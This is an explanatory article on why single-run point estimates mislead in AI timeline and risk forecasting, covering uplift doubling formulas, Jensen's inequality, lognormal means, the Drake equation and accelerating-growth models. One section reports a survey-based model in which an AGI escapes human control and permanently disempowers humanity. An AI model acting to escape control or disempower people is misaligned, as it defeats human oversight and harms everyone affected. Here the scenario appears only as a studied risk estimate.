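# Point Estimates and Uncertainty in AI Forecasting Models

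## Forecasting models, point estimates and distributions

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often come from a model, which is a formula or a computer program combining several formulas. The model turns a few measured or guessed quantities into a date or an amount of computing power. For example, it might estimate the year when AI can do all the programming at an AI company, or the computation used to train the largest AI system of 2030. Forecasters rarely know the inputs precisely. They can choose a single best value for each input and run the model once, or they can assign probabilities to the possible values of each input and calculate the probabilities of the results. Running the model once is quicker and easier to explain, but it can give a different answer from the second method, and it doesn't show how far off that answer might be.

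### From inputs to a date

Many timeline models have the same three inputs at their core: the present level of some measure of AI, its growth rate, and the level it has to reach. If the measure doubles at a steady pace, then

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(level required ÷ present level)

where the logarithm simply counts the doublings still to come.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presents a model of this kind from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles steadily. The milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo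 estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028, 21 months after the post's publication in August 2026.

The point estimate of "May 2028" does not show how much the evidence for those inputs varied. For present uplift, Kokotajlo had a study by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, with results from 1.04 to 1.2, and he treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. A fellow researcher's private estimate was 1.7, for AI research labour as a whole, and an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic averaged 4. Using 1.04 in the formula instead of 2 puts arrival 44 months away, while using 4 puts it 13 months away. For the doubling time, Anthropic's surveys imply about 2 months at face value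 and about 3.5 after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo lengthened that to 5, partly in deference to colleagues.

The same arithmetic can forecast a quantity instead of a date if the present amount is multiplied by the yearly growth factor once for each year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Five years of fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and five years of sixfold growth multiplies it by nearly 7,800. These results differ by a little less than an order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

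Training compute is the total computation developers use to train an AI model. It depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

Effective compute adjusts that figure for better algorithms. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) defines it as compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a developer who doubles both has four times as much effective compute. Efficiency here means how little training compute an algorithm needs to reach a given score, so measuring effective compute requires some test of capability.

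METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed at a stated rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

A model is linear in an input if equal changes in the input always change the output equally, and nonlinear otherwise. The uplift formula is linear in the doubling time, with each extra month of doubling time delaying arrival by 4.25 months. It is nonlinear in the level required, since raising that level from 20 to 40 adds about 5 months and raising it again to 60 adds only 3. It is also nonlinear in the growth rate, even though growth rate and doubling time can each be calculated from the other. A doubling time of 5 months is 2.4 doublings a year.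 Subtracting 1.2 doublings a year delays arrival by 21 months, while adding 1.2 brings it forward by only 7. A forecaster whose uncertainty about the growth rate is symmetric therefore has asymmetric uncertainty about the date. The average output of a nonlinear formula also generally differs from its output at the average input, a result known as Jensen's inequality.

### Best guesses and distributions

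A point estimate is a single number used for an uncertain input. A single run is one calculation of the model with every input set to a point estimate, such as applying the formula to Kokotajlo's three numbers. A distribution describes how probable each possible value of a quantity is.

Forecasting models should use distributions even for inputs that look like measurements. On its older set of test tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. On a revised set of tasks, the estimate fell by about a fifth to 131 days, just above the lower bound of the old interval.

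Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, reproduces a forecast that illustrates the usual ways of summarising a distribution. It is Kokotajlo's forecast, as of early 2026, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (Kokotajlo has since moved it earlier.) The mode, the single most likely year, was 2028. The median, which has half the probability on each side, was 2030. Percentiles generalise the median, so 10% of the probability lies below the 10th percentile and 90% below the 90th. The 80% interval is the range between these two percentiles, and Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The mean is the average of all the values, weighted by probability. A long tail of late dates pulls the mean well past the median, and if the forecaster allows some chance that the event never happens, the mean has no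 finite value.

The most likely year was a poor guide to what Kokotajlo expected, because he gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would have arrived by then. Grouped by US presidential term, the same distribution put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next one, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later, so no single term had a better than even chance.

For inputs that must be positive and that could be wrong by some factor, forecasters often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. The quantity itself then has a long upper tail, and its mode, median and mean come apart. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the doubling time of uplift minus 1 are lognormal, with a median of 5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 10 months. (These figures are invented for illustration.) With the other inputs left at Kokotajlo's values,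 the date depends on which "best guess" goes into the single run:

| Best guess used | Doubling time | Time to arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.7 months | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Median | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Mean | 5.8 months | 25 months | September 2028 |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Independent* confused two such figures when they compared the group's old modal year with the date that its new model gave in a single run at median inputs, and reported the gap as a delay. The group had moved its forecasts later, but part of that gap came from comparing two different kinds of number.

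### How AI forecasters came to use distributions

The best-known early forecasts were single dates or narrow ranges. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the method back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and forecast when computers would match it. This method uses the three-input formula, with the brain's speed as the required level. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

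Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, set out to replace this style of forecast. They built a web application, The Uncertain Future, that broke a person's beliefs about AI timelines into separate components, such as how long Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) would continue, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other great disruption was. For each component, the user drew a probability distribution, so a user who thought one value most likely also had to enter how likely it was. The program listed expert opinions alongside, and the user could defer to them. It then combined the distributions, through a fixed network of causes and effects, into a distribution over possible futures. The paper contrasts this approach with Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*,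 in which he predicts ranges of dates without attaching probabilities to them.

Rayhawk and colleagues report that, for many users, the "mainline" scenario held less than half of their own total probability. They give no counts, but the result is unsurprising, since if five independent components each have an 80% chance of going as expected, all five do so only 33% of the time. The application was a demonstration with many simplifications. Its network was fixed, so users could express doubt about the numbers but not about how the components were connected.

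Later quantitative forecasting models used the same idea. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated the training compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with the brain and evolution. Its median date was about 2050, but Sarma and colleagues note that it also put substantial probability on the 2030s and 2040s. Tom Davidson's 2023 model produced distributions for how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it.

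Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, built an interactive model whose inputs are distributions. It starts from a historical rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. It multiplies that rate by a lognormal factor, because progress in the systems that matter for the forecast may be faster or slower than in vision. Compounded over ten years, the central rate cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 10,000, while the ends of the interval give factors of about 275 and more than 50 million.

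Leading timeline models now use simulations. METR's model has 8 parameters and the AI Futures Project's has 33, and both run many times on inputs drawn from ranges. Headlines and scenarios still often quote a single date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opened with Kokotajlo naming 2027 as the year of the intelligence explosion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put 2027 in its title, and its text gave a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028.

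### What a single run can get wrong

Instead of running a model once, forecasters can propagate the uncertainty, which means working out the distribution of the output from the distributions of the inputs. For models with many uncertain inputs, they usually do this by Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times on randomly drawn inputs and collecting the results. The invented example above needs no simulation because its only uncertain input is the doubling time and the formula is linear in it. The time to arrival is therefore lognormal, like the doubling time, with a median of 21 months and an 80% interval from about 11 to 42 months, or mid-2027 to early 2030.

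A single run of a forecasting model gives one estimate and no range, so the common complaint that single runs understate the spread of possible outcomes is literally true but uninformative. The complaint is useful only when the forecaster has added a range by some other means, such as extra runs with optimistic and pessimistic inputs or a margin set by judgement, because one can then ask whether that range is too narrow. There are better questions to ask about the single run itself, and each can be answered for the example.

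In this model, a single run at the median doubling time gives exactly the median arrival date, which is more than three months before the mean. But the AI Futures Project warns that its own model, run with every input at its median, sometimes gives a date significantly different from the median of its simulations.

In the example, the missing range around the forecast date is more than two and a half years wide, even though the date is given to the month. The range would be wider if present uplift and the uplift required were also uncertain.

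A single run can also give the wrong probability for an event. Under the distribution, the Automated Coder has a 32% chance of arriving before 2028. A run at the median puts the arrival later than that, which implies a probability of zero if the run is read as a yes-or-no answer, and a run at the mode puts it before 2028, which implies 100%. The median run gets this probability wrong even though its median date is exactly right.

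All of these comparisons concern parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of a model's inputs. They do not cover structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right form and includes the right factors. For example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than the steady doubling in their simple formula. A wider distribution over the doubling time would not capture this, because the formula still holds the doubling time constant, whatever its value.

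## How nonlinear formulas change the average and the range

Suppose a forecaster is unsure how fast AI's coding uplift is growing, and thinks 1.2 and 3.6 doublings a year are equally likely. With the other inputs at Kokotajlo's values, the Automated Coder is either 42 or 14 months away, an average of 28 months. A single run at the average rate gives Kokotajlo's 21 months, seven months less. The forecaster's beliefs are symmetric around the average rate, so the difference comes entirely from the formula's nonlinearity.

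### Jensen's inequality

The direction of such a gap depends on which way the function curves. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so that the graph bends like a cup. It is concave if the line never passes above the graph, which then bends like a cap. Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, states that for a convex function f and an uncertain input X,

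E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E stands for the mean. The left side is the mean of the outputs, and the right side is a single run at the mean input. For a concave function the inequality points the other way. A straight line is both convex and concave, so in a linear model the two sides are equal.

With two equally likely inputs, the graph shows the mean output as the midpoint of the straight line joining the two points, and the output of a single run at the mean input as the point on the curve directly below it. The general proof uses the tangent to the curve at the mean input, m. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so f(x) ≥ f(m) + f′(m)(x − m) for every x, where f′ is the slope. Averaging both sides removes the last term, because x − m averages to zero, and leaves Jensen's inequality, that the mean of f(x) is at least f(m).

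The formula for time to arrival is convex in the growth rate, as in the opening example, but concave in the required uplift, because each doubling adds more than the last. If the required uplift is equally likely to be 20 or 60, the waits are 21.2 and 29.4 months, with a mean of 25.3, whereas a run at the mean uplift of 40 gives 26.4. A single run at the mean inputs therefore gives a date earlier than the mean date when the growth rate is uncertain, and later when the required uplift is uncertain. When both are uncertain, the two errors partly cancel, although in these examples the growth-rate error is more than six times the other.

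### How large the gap is

Jensen's inequality gives only a direction. A standard approximation gives the size:

E[f(X)] ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m)s²

Here m is the mean of the input, s is its standard deviation (a measure of its spread around the mean), and f″ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The approximation comes from replacing f near m with the sum of a constant, a term in x − m and a term in (x − m)². The x − m term averages to zero, as before, and (x − m)² averages to s². The gap between the mean output and the single run is therefore half the curvature times s², so halving the input's standard deviation cuts the gap to a quarter.

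A wait is a fixed distance divided by a growth rate, so the mean wait exceeds the wait from the single run by a fraction of about (s/m)². A growth rate uncertain by 10% adds about 1% to the mean wait, and one uncertain by 20% adds about 4%. In the opening example the standard deviation is half the mean, so the approximation adds 25%, while the true figure is 33%. The approximation leaves out the higher powers of x − m, which matter when the uncertainty is wide.

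The standard deviation of the output is approximately s multiplied by the absolute value of the slope at m. The range therefore shrinks in proportion to the input's uncertainty, while the shift in the mean shrinks with the square of that uncertainty. If a growth rate is uncertain by 10%, the wait is uncertain by about 10% in each direction, but its mean moves by only 1%. When a forecaster runs such a formula once with fairly well-known inputs, leaving out the range matters much more than getting the centre slightly wrong.

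The approximation can also fail completely. A normal (bell-curve) distribution for the growth rate puts a little probability on rates arbitrarily close to zero, which give arbitrarily long waits. The mean wait is therefore infinite, even if the forecaster discards all negative rates, but the approximation still gives a plausible number of years.

### Why the median behaves differently

If a model has one uncertain input, and its output only rises or only falls as that input increases, then the median input gives the median output, however sharply the function curves. When the function rises, inputs below the median give lower outputs than the median input does, and inputs above it give higher ones, so half the probability still lies on each side. Other percentiles carry over the same way, except that a falling function reverses their order. If faster growth shortens the wait, for example,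 the 10th percentile of the growth rate gives the 90th percentile of the wait. Three runs of such a model, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the input, therefore give the exact median forecast and 80% interval.

With more than one uncertain input, running a model at the median inputs may not give the median output. Suppose two independent tasks each have a 60% chance of taking 1 month and a 40% chance of taking 10. The median for each is 1 month, so a single run at the medians gives a total of 2 months. But both tasks finish quickly only 36% of the time, and the median total is 11 months. For the same reason, a single run of the AI Futures Project's model at median inputs can differ from the median of its simulations.

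Forecasters usually fit trends in computing power to the logarithm of compute, because steady growth then appears as a straight line. They extend the line to get a central value for the logarithm, then raise 10 to that power to return to ordinary units. If the errors are symmetric in logarithms, the central value is both the mean and the median of the logarithm. Raising 10 to a power is a rising function, so the resulting forecast is the median amount of compute. It isn't the mean, because the function is also convex.

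For a lognormal distribution, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where e is about 2.718 and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. If the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, the mean is 1.9 times the median. At one order of magnitude it is 14 times the median, and at two it is about 40,000 times. This matters when adding forecasts, because the expected total compute of ten companies is the sum of their ten means, and summing their medians will usually give a much smaller number.

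### One uncertain growth rate, two averages

A hypothetical forecaster thinks training compute will grow by 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, with equal probability. These invented figures correspond to growth of about 3.2, 4.5 and 6.3 times a year, a slightly wider range than the four to six times that Sarma and colleagues report. The forecaster wants to know how much compute will have grown after five years, and how long it will take to grow by five orders of magnitude.

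| Growth rate (orders of magnitude a year) | Growth after five years | Time to gain five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 times | 10 years |
| 0.65 | 1,778 times | 7.7 years |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 6.25 years |
| Mean of the three results | about 4,030 times | 8.0 years |
| Single run at the mean rate | 1,778 times | 7.7 years |

The same uncertainty about the growth rate makes the mean growth 2.3 times what the single run gives, but makes the mean wait only three and a half months (less than 4%) longer than in the single run. Whether a point estimate of the growth rate is good enough therefore depends on the question it is used to answer.

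The approximation from earlier explains the difference. The standard deviation of the three rates is about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or 19% of the mean. For the wait, the correction is the square of 19%, or a little under 4%. For the amount of compute, the growth rate is in the exponent and is multiplied by five years, so a spread of 0.12 orders of magnitude a year becomes 0.61 orders of magnitude, or a factor of four in each direction.

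The gap between the two corrections widens as the forecast reaches further ahead. After one year, mean growth is only 4% above the single run. After ten years, the single run gives 3.2 million-fold growth and the mean is 34 million-fold, almost eleven times as much. The correction to the wait stays just under 4% whether compute has to grow by one order of magnitude or by ten, because adding orders of magnitude multiplies every possible wait by the same factor.

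The means are also inconsistent with each other in a way that the medians are not. Mean growth after five years is about 4,030 times, but the mean time to reach that growth is nearly 5.8 years (7.2, 5.5 and 4.5 years at the three rates). Median growth after five years is 1,778 times, and the median time to reach that growth is exactly five years. A forecast that converts between dates and amounts is easier to keep consistent if it uses medians throughout.

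The ranges are also lopsided. A growth rate 23% above the mean shortens the wait by 19%, while one 23% below lengthens it by 30%. The same changes multiply or divide the amount of compute by 5.6, which puts it 8,200 above the single run's 1,778 or 1,500 below it. Adding an equal margin on both sides of 1,778 therefore gives the wrong range, however wide the margin is.

If the growth rate is normally distributed instead of taking three values, the mean has an exact formula. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the yearly growth rate, measured in natural logarithms, and let T be the number of years. Then

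mean growth = exp(mT + s²T²/2)

while the median growth is exp(mT). The ratio of mean to median is exp(s²T²/2), and since T appears squared in the exponent, this ratio increases faster than exponentially with the horizon. With the same mean and standard deviation as the three rates (1.50 and 0.28 in natural logarithms), the mean after five years is about 4,800 times, against the same median of 1,778. After ten years the mean is 53 times the median. By then compute has only an 8% chance of exceeding its own mean, because a small number of very fast futures account for most of the average. Models in which AI speeds up its own development can be more extreme still, since some of them reach infinity in a finite time.

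The T² term applies when growth has one fixed rate that the forecaster doesn't know. If the rate varies independently from year to year around a known average, good and bad years partly cancel, and the exponent contains s²T/2 instead. The mean after five years is then only 22% above the median. A forecaster who estimates s from yearly ups and downs in past data therefore needs a different formula from one who estimates it from disagreement about the long-run trend, even if both get the same value.

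### Products of uncertain factors

Many forecasting models multiply their inputs, such as compute and software efficiency. A product is linear in each factor when the others stay fixed, and for independent factors this gives a simple result, which is that the mean of the product is the product of the means. A single run with every factor at its mean gives exactly the right mean, however uncertain the factors are. (When the factors are correlated, the means alone are no longer enough.)

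The mean of a product may be far from a typical value. Suppose that compute and software efficiency will each grow either 10 times or 1,000 times, with equal probability and independently. Each has a mean growth of 505 times, so the mean growth in effective compute is 505 × 505, or about 255,000 times. But effective compute can only grow 100 times (25% probability), 10,000 times (50%) or a million times (25%). None of these results is near the mean, and there is a 75% chance that effective compute grows 10,000 times or less.

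Multiplying more independent uncertain factors widens the gap between the product's mean and its median. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, so the product tends towards a lognormal distribution. Each factor adds to the spread of the logarithm, and the mean of a lognormal distribution rises further above its median as that spread increases.

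### From an expected number to the chance of none

A correct mean can still lead to a very wrong probability if the model has one more nonlinear step. The best-known demonstration concerns extraterrestrial life. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one implies many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. The usual calculation behind it is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. The result, N, is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, and people almost always calculate it from point estimates.

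Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that point estimates create the paradox. Their first example is a toy model that multiplies nine factors to get the probability that intelligent life arises around a star. Each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. They first set every factor to its mean of 0.1 and then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The middle column and bottom row of this table are their results. The other two figures in the right-hand column follow from the rule for independent products.

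| Quantity | Single run at the means | With uncertain factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of life per star | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Mean expected number of civilisations | 100 | 100 |
| Probability that the galaxy is empty | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 21.45% |

The single run gets the first two rows exactly right. The error of more than 42 orders of magnitude comes from the last step. When a large number of stars each have a small, independent chance of producing a civilisation, the probability that none of them does is close to e^(−N). This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its mean is at least e^(−100), its value at the mean N, and a single run at the mean N can only understate the chance of an empty galaxy.

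The understatement is enormous because e^(−N) is close to 1 when N is well below 1 and practically zero once N is above 10. The average chance of an empty galaxy therefore depends on how often N is small, and you can infer almost nothing about that from the mean of N. Each factor can be at most twice its mean, but it can be any number of times smaller. If all nine factors were 0.06 instead of 0.1, N would be 1 and the galaxy would have a 37% chance of being empty. In the toy model, N has a median of about 9 and an 80% interval from 0.12 to 224, and it is below its mean of 100 in 82% of cases.

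The second-order approximation gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁹, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the single run's result but still far below 21%. It relies on the curvature at N = 100, which doesn't show how the function behaves near N = 0, where nearly all of the 21% comes from. A forecaster with a model of this kind has to use the whole distribution.

Sandberg and colleagues then moved to the real Drake equation and described the uncertainty in two ways. They first calculated N many times, each time picking a published estimate of each factor at random. The values had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% of them were below 1. The paper uses the share below 1 as a stand-in for the chance of an empty galaxy, since the two differ by only about one percentage point. In contrast, 64% of the original published estimates of N were above 100, and anyone who took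 one of those at face value would have considered an empty galaxy practically impossible.

For the second method, they chose their own distributions based on the scientific evidence. The mean of N was 27 million and the median was 0.32. They found a 52% chance that N is below 1 and a nearly 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The distribution of N was far from lognormal, because seven factors are too few to produce a lognormal distribution when one of them is as uncertain as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. They modeled the rate at which life begins as lognormal, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

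That choice largely determines the result. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that N is below 1 is still 41%, and moving the median rate up by ten orders of magnitude has little effect. Someone who thinks biologists know much more than this about the origin of life will get a smaller chance of an empty galaxy, so the 52% is only as reliable as the paper's estimate of how little scientists know. The underlying argument depends less on that estimate, because setting independent factors at their means produces an error in a definite direction, and the toy model gives a one-in-five chance of an empty galaxy from factors that are uncertain over a range of only 0 to 0.2.

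### The same method applied to AI catastrophe

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). The essay estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once invented, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. It adapts a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. In the table, an aligned system is one that pursues the goals its developers intended.

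| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
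| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% |

The respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, not far from the product. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied six answers, one for each step, drawn separately from random respondents. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure for the overall risk is 1.6%. The Future Fund, the philanthropic fund whose contest prompted the essay, had a central estimate of 15% and had said that a figure of 3% would greatly change its priorities.

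Froolow explains the drop from 18.7% by saying that low and high answers do not cancel in a product. One answer of 10% reduces the product to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and no later answer can make up for it, since even 100% leaves the product unchanged. This correctly explains why so many of the simulated results are small. It does not by itself explain why the average would fall, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means.

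The average fell because Froolow calculated the 1.6% as a geometric mean of odds. To calculate one, a forecaster converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n probabilities, and converts the result back into a probability. The averages for the six steps in the table are also geometric means of odds. Multiplying ordinary means of independent probabilities gives the mean of their product, but this generally doesn't work for geometric means of odds.

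In a smaller invented case, a catastrophe needs two steps, and for each step half the respondents answer 1% and half answer 99%. The ordinary mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 50% for each step, so a single run using either average gives 25%. Mixing the answers at random gives products of 0.01%, 0.99% (twice) and 98.01%. The ordinary mean of these four products is still 25%, so propagating the uncertainty has not changed it. Their geometric mean of odds is 2.6%. The respondents' answers are the same throughout, and the whole reduction comes from the choice of average.

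Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in its 2023 contest, but said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Zach Stein-Perlman objected to the averaging in the comments on the announcement, Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). He called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant and wrote that the headline figure should have been the ordinary mean of the simulated probabilities, 9.7%. This is six times the published figure and well above the 3% that the Future Fund had named.

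The case for the ordinary mean is strongest when someone has to act on the number. Suppose an insurer covers 200 buildings, of which half have a 1% chance of burning down this year and half have a 19% chance, and nobody can tell which are which. The insurer should expect 20 fires, which matches the ordinary mean of 10%. The geometric mean of odds is 4.6%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would collect less than half of what it had to pay out. The same reasoning holds for a single building, or a single planet, if the spread of probabilities represents uncertainty about which situation it is in. The overall probability is then the average of the risks in each situation, weighted by how probable each situation is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the same rule when combining experts' forecasts. If one expert gives an event a 1% probability and another gives it 10%, with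 no reason to trust either more, the essay recommends the ordinary mean, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, about 3.2%.

Another commenter on Schukraft's post, Ted Sanders, explained why the Fermi calculation does not carry over to the AI model. The expected number of civilisations and the probability of having none are different quantities, and both can be high at once. The AI model's output is already the probability of the event, so the model has no step like the one from N to e^(−N), which produced the whole error in the toy galaxy. Sanders softened part of this criticism after rereading the essay and seeing that it used the geometric mean to pool different people's answers.

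The geometric mean of odds has real support as a way to pool forecasts. Jaime Sevilla defended it in the same discussion, arguing that it has performed best when researchers combined forecasts of complex events and checked them against what happened. He also pointed out that the ordinary mean gives a lone dissenter a lot of influence, since one expert in ten who is certain of disaster keeps the average at 10% or more whatever the others think. The geometric mean has the opposite problem, because a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. Froolow had avoided this by changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, while Sevilla suggested trimming extreme answers to the 5th and 95th percentiles.

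The two sides are partly answering different questions. If 42 people have each seen some of the evidence, their answers are imperfect estimates of the same risk, and it is reasonable to pool them with whichever rule has the best record. After pooling, the ordinary mean is the right way to average over any remaining uncertainty about which kind of world this is. Froolow's simulation mixes these two tasks because it first turns the respondents' answers into thousands of possible worlds and then pools the worlds as if they were forecasters. For deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk, the ordinary mean of 9.7% is the better summary of that simulation.

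Sevilla thought the assumption that the answers for the six steps are independent was a bigger problem than the choice of average. People who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others, and picking each answer from a different person removes that correlation. Sevilla would have multiplied each respondent's six answers together first and then pooled the products. Froolow did this calculation in reply to a reader of the original essay, and got 2.3% for the geometric mean of odds and 17.3% for the ordinary mean. Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary mean and brings it close to the 18.7% that the essay was meant to correct.

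The claim that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3% depends on the same random mixing. It also takes the six steps as given, and Froolow left doubts about the model's structure for a later essay. But the spread can be useful even to someone who rejects the 1.6%, because it led to a recommendation that no single average of the survey could have produced. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* compares the simulated worlds where the risk is below 3% with those where it is above 35%, to see which answers separate them. Among the steps about an AGI out of human control, the most informative is whether it could disempower humanity. This is also the step on which the self-described experts, at 75.9%, differed most from the full group, at 57.0%. Froolow concludes that funders should put more money into finding out how hard a misaligned AGI would be to contain.

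## Accelerating growth and yes-or-no thresholds

The formula for time to arrival assumes steady doubling, but many forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. In models with this feedback, a small change in one input can make the difference between growth that runs away within a few years and growth that gradually slows. A single run produces one of these outcomes without showing how close the inputs were to producing the other.

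### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI takes d years, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

d + db + db² + … + dbⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)

years (for any b other than 1). If b is below 1, bⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

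time to infinity = d ÷ (1 − b)

If b is exactly 1, every doubling takes d years and the total time grows without limit. If b is above 1, each doubling is slower than the last and the total time grows even faster. With a first doubling of one year, the measure reaches infinity after 5 years if b is 0.8 and after 10 years if b is 0.9, but never if b is 1.0.

A forecaster who thinks those three values are equally likely, and who runs the formula once at the middle value, gets 10 years. This is the correct median, because "never" counts as later than any date. But the forecast has no finite mean, and the single run doesn't show the one-in-three chance of never reaching infinity. If the three values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 instead, the single run gives "never", which is again the median, but it doesn't show the one-in-three chance of reaching infinity within 10 years.

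The mean can be infinite even when "never" is ruled out. If b is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the median is still 10 years, but values just below 1 give such long waits that the mean is infinite. Averaging only the simulated runs that end in arrival doesn't help either, because that average ignores the chance of "never". In the first example it is 7.5 years, and it would still be 7.5 if the chance of "never" rose to 90%. Reporting the probability of arrival and the median separately is clearer.

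No real quantity becomes infinite, so forecasters usually care about some finite level. The dividing line at b = 1 is then a steep slope instead of a cliff, and its steepness depends on how far away the level is. These are the waits in years when the first doubling takes one year:

| b | 8-fold growth (3 doublings) | 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | Million-fold (20 doublings) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
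| 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 20 | never |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 16 | 57 | never |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 26 | 187 | never |

Three doublings take about the same time in every row, but million-fold growth takes anywhere from 5 to 187 years. A forecaster who has seen only three doublings can hardly tell which row is right.

### A random model of the world economy

Researchers applied this mathematics to human history long before they applied it to AI. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted 2,000 years of world population to an equation in which a larger population grows faster. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a related equation to gross world product, the output of the whole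 world economy. Roughly,

growth rate = s × yᴮ + δ + random shocks

where y is output and δ is a constant, negative in the fit described below, for the rate at which productive capacity decays. If δ and the shocks are left out, a doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2ᴮ, so b is 2⁻ᴮ. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last.

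Because of the shocks, the same equation can produce paths that explode and paths that fade away. Roodman assigns a date of infinity to the paths that never explode, so the median is still well defined. In the preferred fit, which uses data from 10,000 BCE onwards, the median year of explosion is 2047.

Fitting the model to data going back to 1 million BCE shows how misleading a run without randomness can be. World output then was about $50 million a year. At that level, the growth term in the fitted equation is about 0.0032% a year, slightly less than the decay of 0.0040%. Without random shocks, output shrinks towards zero and civilisation never begins. With them, 2.2% of histories eventually take off. Of the 99 that Roodman plotted, one did. Starting from 2019 output, an explosion is practically certain under the same fit.

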